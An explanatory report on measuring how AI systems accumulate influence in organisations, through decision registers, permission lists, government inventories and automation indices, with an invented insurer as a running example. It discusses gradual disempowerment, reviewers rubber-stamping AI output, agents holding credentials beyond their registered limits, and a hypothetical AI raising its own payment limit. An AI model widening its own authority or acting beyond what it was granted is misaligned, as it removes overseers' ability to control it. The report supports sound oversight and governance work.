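# Measuring the accumulated influence of AI systems in organisations: decision rights, dependence and removability

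## What accumulated influence is, and why accuracy, speed and cost do not show it

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to recommend, and sometimes make, decisions that employees used to make, such as whether to pay an insurance claim or which job applicants to interview. A system's accumulated influence is its total effect on an organisation's decisions over months or years, rather than in any single case. This influence can grow even if the system does not improve. Managers may give it more kinds of decision, and the employees who check its advice may stop disputing it. Those employees may also lose the skills to work without it, or removing it may become too expensive.

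The usual measures of an AI system at work are accuracy, speed and cost. They describe the quality and price of its output, but not whose judgement produced the outcome. Measuring that requires some distinctions that older work on organisations already supplies.

### Decision rights, authority and influence

A decision right is the recognised authority to make, approve, veto or change a given kind of decision. At an insurer, a claims handler may have the right to approve payments up to a certain sum, while a supervisor has the right to reverse them. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026), a framework for research teams that mix people and AI, treats proposing, approving, executing, redirecting and stopping as separate permissions. An AI agent acting as a critic may find a fault in a piece of work but have no authority to stop it. Saying that "the AI handles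 claims" therefore does not specify who holds each permission.

Formal authority belongs to whoever may decide under the organisation's rules. Real authority belongs to whoever's judgement in fact settles the outcome, whoever signs. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a model around this distinction. A superior and a subordinate must choose one project out of several. The superior can always overrule the subordinate, but whether she does so depends on what she knows. With probability E she learns how the projects would turn out, and she picks the one she likes best. Otherwise she knows nothing useful about them. The subordinate, for his part, learns how they would turn out with probability e, and proposes his own favourite. An uninformed superior approves that proposal, because a blind choice of her own could be much worse and his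 choice has some chance of suiting her too. The subordinate thus has real authority with probability

(1 − E) × e

although he never holds the right to decide. Rubber-stamping is the sensible course in this model for a superior who knows less than her subordinate and whose aims roughly match his.

Influence is wider than authority of either kind. A system that only sets the order in which handlers see claims may change some outcomes without deciding anything. Dependence is how much worse the organisation performs without the AI system. Removability is whether, how fast and at what cost the organisation can remove the system and keep working. Dependence and removability can vary independently. A firm may depend heavily on a system that it could swap for a rival product within a week, or gain little from one that a long contract makes expensive to drop.

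You can learn almost nothing about accumulated influence from a single decision. A claims handler who accepts one recommendation may have reached the same answer on her own. The pattern appears only over time and across many decisions, and organisations easily miss it because each step looks minor when someone approves it. For example, one manager might raise the limit below which the system pays claims without review, and another might raise it again six months later. Each has a good reason for their own change, but nobody approves the combined increase.

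### How influence grows while capability stays the same

Aghion and Tirole's formula shows how an AI system can gain influence without getting any better. Suppose the AI takes the subordinate's place and has a useful recommendation in 90% of cases (e = 0.9). If the human reviewers know enough to judge for themselves in half of all cases, the AI settles 45% of outcomes. If they know enough in only a fifth of cases, it settles 72%. These numbers are only illustrative.

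Several ordinary pressures push E down while formal authority stays where it was. A superior who oversees more subordinates learns less about the work of each. When delay costs money, she investigates briefly before approving, or skips the investigation. When several superiors share the benefit of checking, each can leave it to the others. Good performance matters as well. In the model the superior stops learning more at the point where

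(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

Here B is the value to her of her preferred project, α is the average fraction of that value she receives when the subordinate's preferred project goes ahead instead, and g′(E) is the cost to her of a little more knowledge, which rises with E. The left side is smaller when the subordinate is more reliable, meaning better prepared (higher e) or closer to her in aims (higher α), so she checks less.

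Aghion and Tirole's model assumes a subordinate who works harder when he expects to get his way, which is a poor description of software. Its account of how much a busy superior bothers to find out still applies well.

A system's influence also depends on organisational rules and on what people believe about it. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, review research on how people respond to machines and observe that delegation and company rules can give authority to a machine's output. They describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which people played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Each participant played with a person or a bot, and the experimenters told some the truth about their partner and misled others. The bots were better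 than people at drawing out cooperation, until players learned that they were bots. The same program had different effects depending on what people believed about it, though a laboratory game is very different from work in a claims department.

In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published field data on how people use Claude Code, its agent for writing software. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that, in the longest-running sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months, and that the rise was smooth across model releases. If better models were the only cause, one would expect a jump at each release, so Anthropic inferred that users were allowing more of what the models could already do. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since users may also have brought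 longer tasks.

The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, reports that interventions by the company's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Capability and trust moved together, so these figures don't show how much of the fall came from each. Less approval also doesn't always mean less attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* relays that experienced users let the agent proceed without approving each step but interrupted it more often when something looked unusual.

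### The gradual disempowerment argument and a reply to it

Much of the current demand for measures of AI influence goes back to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any sudden leap in AI capability and without any AI system seeking power. In its account, large institutions serve people tolerably well today because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which limits how badly they can treat them. If AI takes over the work, institutions will need people less, and people's ability to steer them will also weaken because they will have less to bargain with.

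Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition drives the process, because a firm that insists on strict human oversight loses ground to one that does not. Losses of human influence in one area then spread to others, as when companies use economic power to shape law and public opinion. Eventually, people could be unable to reverse these losses. They support the argument with mechanisms and historical parallels, such as oil-rich states that can ignore their citizens because they rely little on taxing them. They do not measure the process, but they say it should be measured and propose indicators, including the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems and the scale of unsupervised spending by AI systems. They leave open how to tell AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence.

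*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds a feedback loop. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement, it becomes less able to exercise that judgement, which makes the next delegation look more sensible. People end up keeping their votes and formal authority but have little actual power. This too is theory, but an organisation could check its prediction that dependence rises with delegation.

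Tom Davidson disputes the premise that handing decisions to AI is a loss. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that AI that shares their aims could "increase our effective control of the situation". Refusing to hand over decisions could then be a grave mistake. A participant in an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* made a similar argument about companies, saying that shareholders know little of what their companies do and many chief executives do not understand most of it either, yet companies still largely serve their owners.

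This is a good objection to any metric that counts each delegated decision as harm. An insurer whose AI pays valid claims sooner and catches more fraud gets more of what it wants while its staff decide less. But the shareholder comparison depends on having a way out, because owners' ignorance matters less when they can sell their shares and boards can dismiss managers. Kulveit and colleagues also contend that institutions can drift from human interests even while every AI system meets its specification. If so, good results on individual claims would not settle the question.

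Whether people can take decisions back therefore matters a great deal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people routinely delegate while keeping the ability to change objectives, rules and authority, and that the danger begins when they lose that ability permanently. Dependence or temporary delegation is not enough to create that danger.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, make a related distinction for individuals. They count deference to an AI system or loss of skill as disempowerment only if it leaves a person with false beliefs, values that are not their own, or actions that conflict with their values. Someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered under this definition. Sharma and colleagues rated 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude and found severe potential for disempowerment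 in fewer than one in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations on which users had sent feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not establish why, and the mix of people sending feedback may have changed. They assessed private conversations one at a time, whereas an organisation needs to track each type of decision from month to month.

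### An invented insurer

The following example is invented. An insurer decides 10,000 claims a month and introduces no new AI model during the year.

| Claims per month | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| People decide alone | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| People sign off an AI recommendation | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| of which people override the AI | 720 (12%) | 120 (3%) |
| AI settles with no review | 0 | 5,000 |
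| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The override rate is the share of an AI system's recommendations that human reviewers reject or change. Suppose that, for convenience, the insurer counts a recommendation as accurate when it matches the decision the reviewer signed. In January, 5,280 of 6,000 recommendations match (88%), and in December, 3,880 of 4,000 match (97%). Accuracy defined this way is 100% minus the override rate, so it rises nine points only because the override rate falls nine points.

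December's accuracy score of 97% could describe two quite different situations. In one, the AI gives a wrong recommendation in 3% of the reviewed claims, perhaps because these claims are easier than January's, and the reviewers catch all 120 errors. In the other, it is wrong in 12%, or 480 claims, and the reviewers catch 120 and sign the remaining 360. Including the unreviewed claims makes the score more misleading. The AI's answer to those claims is also the final answer, so they always count as agreement. They raise the score to 98.7% (8,880 out of 9,000), and an insurer that abolished review would score 100%.

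The insurer can correct the accuracy figure by having experienced handlers decide a random sample of claims from scratch, without seeing the AI's recommendations, and scoring the AI against their answers. This would measure how often claims are decided correctly, at least by those handlers' standard, but it would not show who decided them.

Cost and speed improve as well. If a person needs 30 minutes to decide a claim alone and six minutes to sign off a recommendation, staff spend 2,600 hours on claims in January and 900 in December, a fall of 65%. Customers presumably wait less. The whole saving comes from moving claims away from people. The year has been a success as measured by accuracy, speed and cost, and it may well have been one overall.

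What has changed is who decides. In January people visibly settled 4,720 claims, the 4,000 they decided alone and the 720 they overrode. In December they visibly settled 1,120. The AI's own share is less certain, because a reviewer who agrees with a recommendation may have thought the claim through or may simply have signed. If every agreeing reviewer exercised independent judgement, the AI settled no claims in January and 5,000 in December. If none did, it settled 5,280 and then 8,880. The ranges are wide and they barely overlap, so real authority has almost certainly moved. How far it has moved, and whether the insurer could reverse the change, depends on facts that the table does not contain:

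- What may the system decide? Someone with the right to do so may have released the 5,000 unreviewed claims to the AI, or a payment limit may have crept upwards with nobody in charge of it.
- What does it do? The AI may apply a fixed rule to small, routine claims, or it may weigh evidence and set the sum in large ones.
- Does human review matter? The reviewers signed 3,880 recommendations unchanged in December, and the insurer needs to know whether they would have noticed a bad one.
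- Who sets the options? If the AI chooses which claims reach a reviewer and which documents appear on the screen, it has a hand in the overrides too.
- Could the insurer work without it? Staff decided 4,000 claims alone in January. Some of those people may have left since, and the rest are out of practice.
- Could the insurer remove it? The answer depends on how long removal would take, what it would cost, and whether customers would go on receiving their payments in the meantime.

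## Recording which decisions an AI system is allowed to make

The invented insurer could not tell from its monthly figures whether anyone had meant to hand over 5,000 claims to the AI. To find out, it would need a decision register, which is a dated list of decision types that states what people and AI systems may each do in them. Much of this information usually exists already in delegation rules, approval forms and software access settings, but someone has to collect it in one place and keep the old versions.

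### Building a decision register

The record should be organised by type of decision. For an insurer, these types might include accepting a claim, setting the sum or referring a case to the fraud team. The insurer can then ask who does what in each, whereas a list of AI systems would show only that it owns a claims model. If the rights differ within a type, that type should be split. For example, small and large claims need separate rows once the AI may pay small claims on its own.

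Then divide each decision into stages. Sebastian, Weill and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from the MIT Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR), use three:

- Frame: define the problem, the constraints and what would count as success.
- Act: gather information, weigh the options, recommend or authorise one, and carry it out.
- Learn: follow the outcomes, answer for them, and change how the organisation makes the decision in future.

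At the insurer, a manager who decides how many wrong payments are tolerable is framing. A handler who works through a claim is acting, and an auditor who samples paid claims and tightens a rule as a result is learning.

Sebastian and colleagues interviewed 27 executives at nine companies. They sort decisions by ambiguity (how clearly the data determine the answer) and by risk (the consequences of a wrong one), and recommend a different division of labour for each combination.

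| Kind of decision | Frame | Act | Learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine: low ambiguity, low risk | The company fixes the rules in advance | AI | AI, while a human process owner monitors patterns |
| Consequential: low ambiguity, high risk | The company sets its risk tolerance and guardrails | AI, while people monitor it and handle exceptions | A human risk owner |
| Exploratory: high ambiguity, low risk | People and AI, by trial | AI, while people monitor it | The people or teams using the AI |
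| Strategic: high ambiguity, high risk | Executive sponsors | People, with support from AI | Executive sponsors |

Sebastian and colleagues' main example is One New Zealand (One NZ), a telecommunications company that had more than fifty AI agents in early 2026. Its leaders ruled that the company must never get a customer's price wrong, and it used that rule to decide which customer interactions could run without a person. The evidence for the scheme is thin. The researchers relied on executives' accounts and material that One NZ approved, and they did not test whether companies that divide decisions this way do better.

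For a register, "act" is also too coarse because it combines recommending, authorising and executing, and an AI system that moves from recommending to authorising gains a great deal of authority. The register should therefore record separately who may propose an answer, approve it, execute it, veto it and stop the system, much as Zheng and colleagues do for research teams. A veto blocks one decision, while a stop halts every decision of that kind. Organisations should also check that the person with the right to stop the system has the means to do it. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a consultancy's survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders, found that 65% could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access.

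Each row of the register also needs an owner. One NZ deploys no agent without a named business owner who is accountable for its results. For an agent that reconciles accounts, that owner was the chief financial officer. An article on ITWeb, a South African technology news site, suggests walking through a failure before launch, such as a customer disputing an action and the company having to recover money. The exercise asks who would investigate, who would authorise the remedy and who could suspend the agent. The register is incomplete if nobody can answer one of these questions.

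For each change, the organisation should record the date, the old and new values, who made the change and why. It should also keep every old version of the record, because the measurement comes from comparing versions.

### A year of changes at the insurer

In January the AI may settle nothing alone. In April a claims manager lets it settle claims of up to £500 without review, because its recommendations have been good. In September her successor raises the limit to £1,000 to clear a backlog. The register, with invented volumes alongside, looks like this:

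| | January | April | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve claims up to £500 | Handler | AI | AI |
| Approve claims of £500 to £1,000 | Handler | Handler | AI |
| Approve claims above £1,000 | Handler | Handler | Handler |
| Veto a payment up to £500 | Supervisor | Nobody | Nobody |
| Veto a payment of £500 to £1,000 | Supervisor | Supervisor | Nobody |
| Stop the system | Head of claims | Head of claims | Head of claims |
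| Change the limit | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| Claims the AI settles alone, per month | 0 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Most it could pay out alone, per month | £0 | £1.5 million | £3.5 million |

In April and again in September, the AI gained the right to approve claims and the supervisor lost the chance to veto them. The September change let the AI settle two-thirds more claims alone and more than doubled the total sum at stake, because the added claims were larger. A limit on each claim does not cap that total. ITWeb's article recommends controls on cumulative activity because many small refunds can add up to a substantial loss.

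Nobody approved a new system that year. The insurer's approval process starts when a department wants to buy or launch software, so changing a number on a settings screen doesn't trigger it. Real firms have similar gaps. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, looked at how firms tested and governed AI during 2026. It found that some firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

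Organisations can widen an AI system's decision rights deliberately. One NZ's marketing teams check the customer groups that an agent selects before they launch a campaign, and they may give it more autonomy as their confidence grows. They first used agents to create campaign content and are now developing campaigns that agents would run from end to end. Sebastian and colleagues observe that this moves the work from low-risk exploratory decisions to high-risk strategic ones and raises new questions about who is accountable. Dated entries in a record of decision rights would let the company see when it first allowed agents to make high-risk decisions.

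The register should record how many decisions the AI makes alongside its decision rights, because either can change without the other. If repair costs fell, more claims would come in under the AI's limit, and it would settle more of them even though nobody had changed that limit in the register.

### Who decides, and who may change the decider

The insurer's register does not record who may change the limit, and that right matters more than any single approval. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) bases its definition of autonomy on this point. The paper concerns computer systems whose code AI can rewrite, but its terms also apply here.

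A decision point is a place where a choice has to be made. Tan specifies it by the options, the information available at the time, and the standard for judging the result. A decider is the person, fixed rule or AI model that turns that information into a choice. The binding time is when the choice becomes fixed. Tan distinguishes occupancy, which is about who makes the choice at a decision point, from revision authority, which is about who may change the decider.

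When the insurer handles a claim, the options are to pay, refuse or refer it, the information is the claim file, and the standard might be a correct payment at reasonable cost. Below the limit, the AI is the decider, and its choice binds when the money is paid. The limit is a separate decision point. It binds when the manager saves the setting, and it then determines who decides thousands of later claims. Tan uses the term "dominance" for this relation, in which a choice at one point defines what another point is. In the systems Tan describes, rarer decisions have higher stakes. A design choice may take months and shape everything below it, whereas a running program makes choices in nanoseconds or milliseconds that each matter little. If the insurer only counts decisions, it gives almost all the weight to the least important ones.

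An AI system can have either occupancy or revision authority without the other. A model that settles 5,000 claims a month but cannot alter its limit, its rules or its training has high occupancy and no revision authority, and Tan would not call it autonomous. If the insurer then removed the model and had an AI coding agent rewrite the fixed rule that sorts claims, ordinary software would decide every claim. A count of decisions made by AI would fall to zero, even though an AI system wrote the rule.

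Tan grades revision authority on a ladder of three rungs:

- Self-tuning: the AI adjusts settings inside an existing program. At the insurer, it might raise its own payment limit whenever recent errors are few.
- Self-rewriting: the AI writes a new program to do the same job.
- Self-architecting: the AI changes the design itself, which can alter the checks on its own changes. Tan regards this rung as aspirational.

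Tan also distinguishes between weak and strong forms by who starts the change. In the weak form, a manager asks for a rewrite. In the strong form, the AI detects that tuning no longer works and begins the rewrite itself. Tan argues that at every grade, people should decide the system's purpose and what counts as correct. A claim that a system has reached a grade should also rest on evidence an auditor can inspect, such as a code change with its test results.

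Tan also distinguishes settings from code, which explains how the insurer's limit could move so easily. The same threshold can be a setting in a configuration file or code in a program, depending on the convention the designers chose. In many organisations a colleague must review a change to code, but one person can change a setting. Whether one person can extend an AI system's authority without review may therefore depend on where a programmer put the limit.

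Tan's paper is conceptual and contains no measurements, and its examples, databases and schedulers, are very different from an insurance department. Still, it suggests adding two columns to any register to record who may change the decider and who may start such a change.

### The permission list proposed for AI companies

The closest published proposal to a decision register is the AI permission list, which comes from research on AI companies. It sets out the actions that AI systems may take and how much human review or approval, if any, each requires. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes the list as one of fourteen metrics for how far AI is automating AI research and how this affects human oversight.

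A company would first choose which actions to track. Chan and colleagues suggest modifying production code (the code that live services run on), starting training runs, deploying models, and gaining access to sensitive systems or data. The company would then ask its teams what their AI systems are permitted to do, and record a default permission level for each action, such as "no review required". It would also record notable deviations, for example a team that lets its agents start small training runs without approval when a person normally has to approve them. The company would have to update the list regularly.

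Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of listing the decisions AI systems may make as moderate to high, because any company that uses agents for research must already have decided what those agents are allowed to do. They name the list among the most feasible places to start for companies that want to track how automation affects oversight. If AI systems may take significant actions without review, they take this as a sign that more of the work is automated and that more oversight may be needed. They do not treat the list as a measure of how much oversight takes place.

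The actions on the list still have to be defined, specifically enough to be meaningful and generally enough to compare between companies. "Modifying production code" is too broad, because it covers both correcting a typo on a help page and changing the login system, but an action described in terms of one company's internal tools would mean little at another. The list also doesn't account for reliability. An AI system that made far fewer errors than the people it replaced could need less oversight with a wide permission than a worse system would need with a narrow one.

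Publishing a detailed list could also expose security practices and weak points. Chan and colleagues consider high-level summaries less sensitive, such as a statement that AI systems cannot modify production code on their own. Companies would collect most of the fourteen metrics themselves, so they could understate their automation for fear of government intervention. Independent third parties could help corroborate the results.

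So far this is a proposal. Chan and colleagues do not publish such a list for any company, so there is no baseline for judging whether an AI laboratory gives its systems unusually wide permissions. They also do not include the list among the most promising metrics for confidential reports to governments. The metrics they prefer for that purpose include a survey of how AI takes part in high-stakes decisions.

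### What official inventories record

Public bodies already collect information about AI use on a large scale, but very little of it concerns decision rights. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, requires them to list their AI uses every year. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, keeps that requirement and adds minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets the questions agencies must answer and exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies from the inventory.

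Agencies must state the problem the AI is meant to solve, its expected benefits, its outputs, its stage of development, its supplier, the data behind it and whether it involves personal information. For high-impact uses in full deployment, they also report on testing, independent review, monitoring, operator training, fail-safes and appeals. There is no question about who makes the final decision, whether a person must approve the output, or how far the system may act alone. Readers may be able to infer some of this from the free-text description of outputs.

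OMB applies a test of decision influence elsewhere in the same guidance. Agencies may omit from their inventories AI that they use for basic or applied research, unless they use it "to control or significantly influence a decision or outcome about individuals". The inventory form has no field for recording the result of this test.

The guidance also lists twenty common uses that an agency can certify collectively unless they are high-impact. They include sorting incoming email, summarising long reports, generating code and implementing security controls for information systems. An agency may therefore report an agent that can change security controls on the same form as software that books meeting rooms, even though permission to change those controls is significant by almost any standard.

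The inventory also does not track changes in authority. It has one field for the date when a use became operational or its pilot began, so an agency could widen an AI system's permissions without altering that entry. The total number of entries does not measure these changes either. According to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*, the total rose from roughly 2,133 in 2024 to more than 3,600 in 2025. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, asked Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution whether better reporting or new uses explained the growth. She said it was "probably both and also NASA", whose inventory had grown sharply. FedScoop also noted that agencies differ widely in how they disclose high-impact uses. The questions changed between the two years too. FEDmanager's *OMB Issuing Updated Guidance on AI Use Cases* reports that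 the "high-impact" label replaced separate treatment of uses that affect rights or safety, and that a single question replaced several about dates.

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment partly records decision rights. Federal departments must complete this questionnaire before they put an automated decision system into service, and must state whether the system will assist a decision-maker or replace a human decision. The questionnaire score places the system at one of four impact levels. At the upper two, the government's directive requires a person to make the final decision. Each assessment covers only one system, so it does not show how decision rights have shifted across a department over time.

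The fourth AI survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), covers how much autonomy financial firms give AI agents. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey. Of those 105, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and executed, and 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments.

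The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), also put full autonomy at 2%, but as a share of AI use cases, whereas the 2026 figure is a share of firms. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reported from the 2024 edition that 55% of use cases involved some automated decision-making and that one in 50 was fully autonomous. A bank with a hundred AI systems, one of them broadly autonomous, would score 1% under the older measure and count as a full "yes" under the newer one. Legal 500 also warns that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed. The matching figures are therefore no evidence that autonomy stood still.

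Survey results can change greatly with the wording of the question and the choice of respondents. In EY's survey, 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, and 21% let them initiate financial transactions. EY surveyed leaders across business and government, not only UK financial firms. "Material business decisions" is also a lower bar than "broad autonomy", since an agent with one narrow but important right would meet it. Firms may also answer their own regulator more cautiously than they answer a consultancy. Without the underlying lists of rights, nobody can tell how much of the gap reflects a real difference in delegation.

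### Broad credentials and unregistered use

A register records an AI system's formal authority, but the system's real authority can be much wider. Chan and colleagues say that documented permissions may not match practice because managers may grant exceptions easily and human approval may be perfunctory.

An agent's credentials can also allow more than the register does, because the agent reaches the payment system through an account with its own limits. If the insurer gave its agent an account designed for senior handlers, the agent might be able to pay £20,000 while the register allows £1,000. According to ITWeb's article, telling an agent to respect a spending limit offers little protection if the payment system lets the agent exceed it. To find authority that the agent holds by accident, the insurer can list every account the agent can use and compare each account's limits with the register.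 To find cases where the agent has used that authority, it can search the payment log for sums above £1,000 that no person approved.

Unregistered use is harder to detect. A handler might paste a difficult claim into a public chatbot and adopt its answer. The register and the payment log would correctly show that she had the right to decide and that she approved the payment, but the judgement would have come from a system the insurer doesn't know she uses. Network records may reveal visits to chatbot sites from office computers, but not from her own phone. To find out about that use, the insurer would have to ask its staff, who will probably answer more honestly if the survey is anonymous.

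## Measuring how much of the work AI leads

Two organisations with identical decision registers can use AI very differently. In one, staff may do most of the work and occasionally ask the system for help. In the other, staff may describe what they want and approve what the system produces. To tell the two apart, an organisation has to list its tasks, rate how people and AI share each one, and add up the ratings.

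Much of the work on this method concerns research and development (R&D) at companies that build AI. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, AI progress could speed up and people could find it harder to follow what they are building. The method would work equally well in other kinds of company, such as an insurer.

### Epoch AI's task list and automation scale

An automation level rates how people and AI share a task, from no AI involvement to AI working with no human in the loop. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, published in June 2026 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, proposes such a scale and a list of tasks to rate. It is modelled on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 jobs in the US economy and the tasks each involves. Economists use O\*NET to estimate how AI might affect employment, but its descriptions are too broad for AI research. For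 example, one task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers nearly everything they do.

Epoch AI's own list has over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The "Run" category, for example, covers monitoring training runs, operating the hardware, and keeping live services reliable. Epoch AI split a task in two when AI would plausibly take over the parts at very different times. It also divided tasks more finely when they depend on "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about them.

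It then rated each task from 0 to 5. Anthropic, which later adopted the scale, labels the levels AL0 to AL5.

| Level | Name | How people and AI share the task |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
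| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The step from AL3 to AL4 matters a great deal for influence. At AL3, a person makes decisions throughout the task, while at AL4 she decides mostly at the start and the end, and the system makes many of the choices in between. She has formal authority to approve the result at both levels, but her real authority at AL4 depends on how well she checks it, which the rating does not measure.

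Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective and the list as a first attempt. It also warns that some tasks may disappear. For example, human researchers write memos to summarise their results, but AI systems might communicate with each other differently. A list based on today's human work would miss progress that AI makes in a completely different way.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

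On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its own research Claude leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this alongside figures on the oversight of its agents and the division of its computing power. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages and other documentation, and used Epoch AI's scale to build a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. For August 2026 it reported that:

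- Claude led 26% of the work (AL4), up from less than 1% in February.
- More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.
- No area of the work was at AL5.

The 90% includes the 26%, so at least 64% of the work was at AL3, where people still make the decisions. The two figures are easy to read as separate. For instance, Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote for Bloomberg that Claude "leads" 26% and "also collaborates" on about 90%. A company could quote the 90% to sound highly automated or the zero at AL5 to sound cautious.

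That zero depends on a strict definition. Epoch AI's wording for AL5 allows a little human involvement, but Anthropic's version, as Mint describes it, requires the AI to act without human involvement in identifying a problem, working out what to do, and developing, testing and deploying a solution. An agent that repaired a fault reported by an employee would fail this test, even if nobody looked at the repair.

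The boundary between AL3 and AL4 may also exaggerate the speed of the change. Suppose that in February much of the work was just below AL4, with staff correcting the AI once or twice per task. A small improvement in the model, or slightly more trust in it, could then move all of that work to AL4 within months. The reported share would rise sharply even though each task had changed only a little. This makes the share hard to extrapolate. The newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, relays an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. The same data would fit a curve that flattens once AI leads all the easier tasks.

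Anthropic plans to publish these metrics regularly. It also plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations monitor them, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic thinks other laboratories could publish comparable figures, but acknowledges that no standard method exists.

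### How weighting changes the answer

A share of "the work" could be a share of tasks, hours or money, and these shares can be very different. In December, the invented insurer's AI settled 5,000 claims without review, while people signed off 4,000 of its recommendations and decided 1,000 claims alone. Suppose these claims averaged £400, £3,000 and £20,000 respectively. On Epoch AI's scale, the unreviewed claims are at AL5, the signed recommendations roughly at AL4, and the claims people decided alone at AL0.

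| Weighted by | AI settles alone (AL5) | People sign off (AL4) | People decide alone (AL0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Value of claims | 5.9% (£2 million) | 35.3% (£12 million) | 58.8% (£20 million) |
| Staff time spent | 0% | 44.4% (400 hours) | 55.6% (500 hours) |

The AI settles half of the claims, but these account for only 5.9% of the money. An insurer worried about a large loss should use the share of money. It should count claims if it wants to know how many customers receive a decision that no employee has considered, since a refused £400 claim may matter a lot to the person who made it.

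Staff time is a poor weight because nobody spends time on the claims that the AI settles alone. The AI could take over thousands more claims and its share would stay at zero. The insurer could instead weight each claim by how long a person would need to decide it. At 30 minutes per claim, the AI's share returns to 50%. This works as long as someone still knows how much time a claim takes by hand.

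Counting every task on a list equally is also a choice of weights. Epoch AI suggests tracking the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated. On an unweighted list, writing a summary would count as much as deciding whether to begin a huge training run. The fraction would also depend on how finely the list divides each kind of work. Epoch AI split up tasks that involve taste, so a simple count gives these tasks more weight than a coarser list would. An organisation should publish its weights with the share and show how much the share changes under at least one reasonable alternative.

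### Raters, records and a changing mix of tasks

AI models can read and rate far more work records than people could, but some human work leaves no record. Two researchers may decide over lunch which experiment to run and write nothing down, while an agent logs every step it takes. Ratings based on written records could therefore understate how much of the thinking people did. People also summarise their work afterwards, and someone who writes "Claude fixed it" may leave out the hour they spent correcting Claude's work.

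Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. A rating model might give too much weight to an agent's account of its own contribution, or misjudge how much a short human instruction shaped the result. Even a company that fears regulation may want the measured share of AI-led work to be high, because a high share advertises its product. A simpler problem would arise if the rating model changed between two rounds, since a newer model might rate the same work differently.

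To check the ratings, the people who did the work could rate a random sample without seeing the model's answers. The current model could also re-rate old records, so that the same model rates both dates. The organisation should report how often people and the model agree about AL3 and AL4 in particular, because high agreement on obvious AL0 tasks would be weak evidence about the 26%.

The AI-led share can also change because the mix of tasks changes. Suppose a research team completes 100 analyses a month and AI leads ten of them. Small analyses then take so little effort that the team adds 50 more a month, all led by AI. The AI-led share rises from 10% to 40% (60 out of 150), although people still lead the same 90 analyses as before. The team can separate this effect from a shift of existing work to AI by recalculating the share with the original mix of tasks, just as statisticians track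 prices using a fixed basket of goods. In this example, the recalculated share is still 10%.

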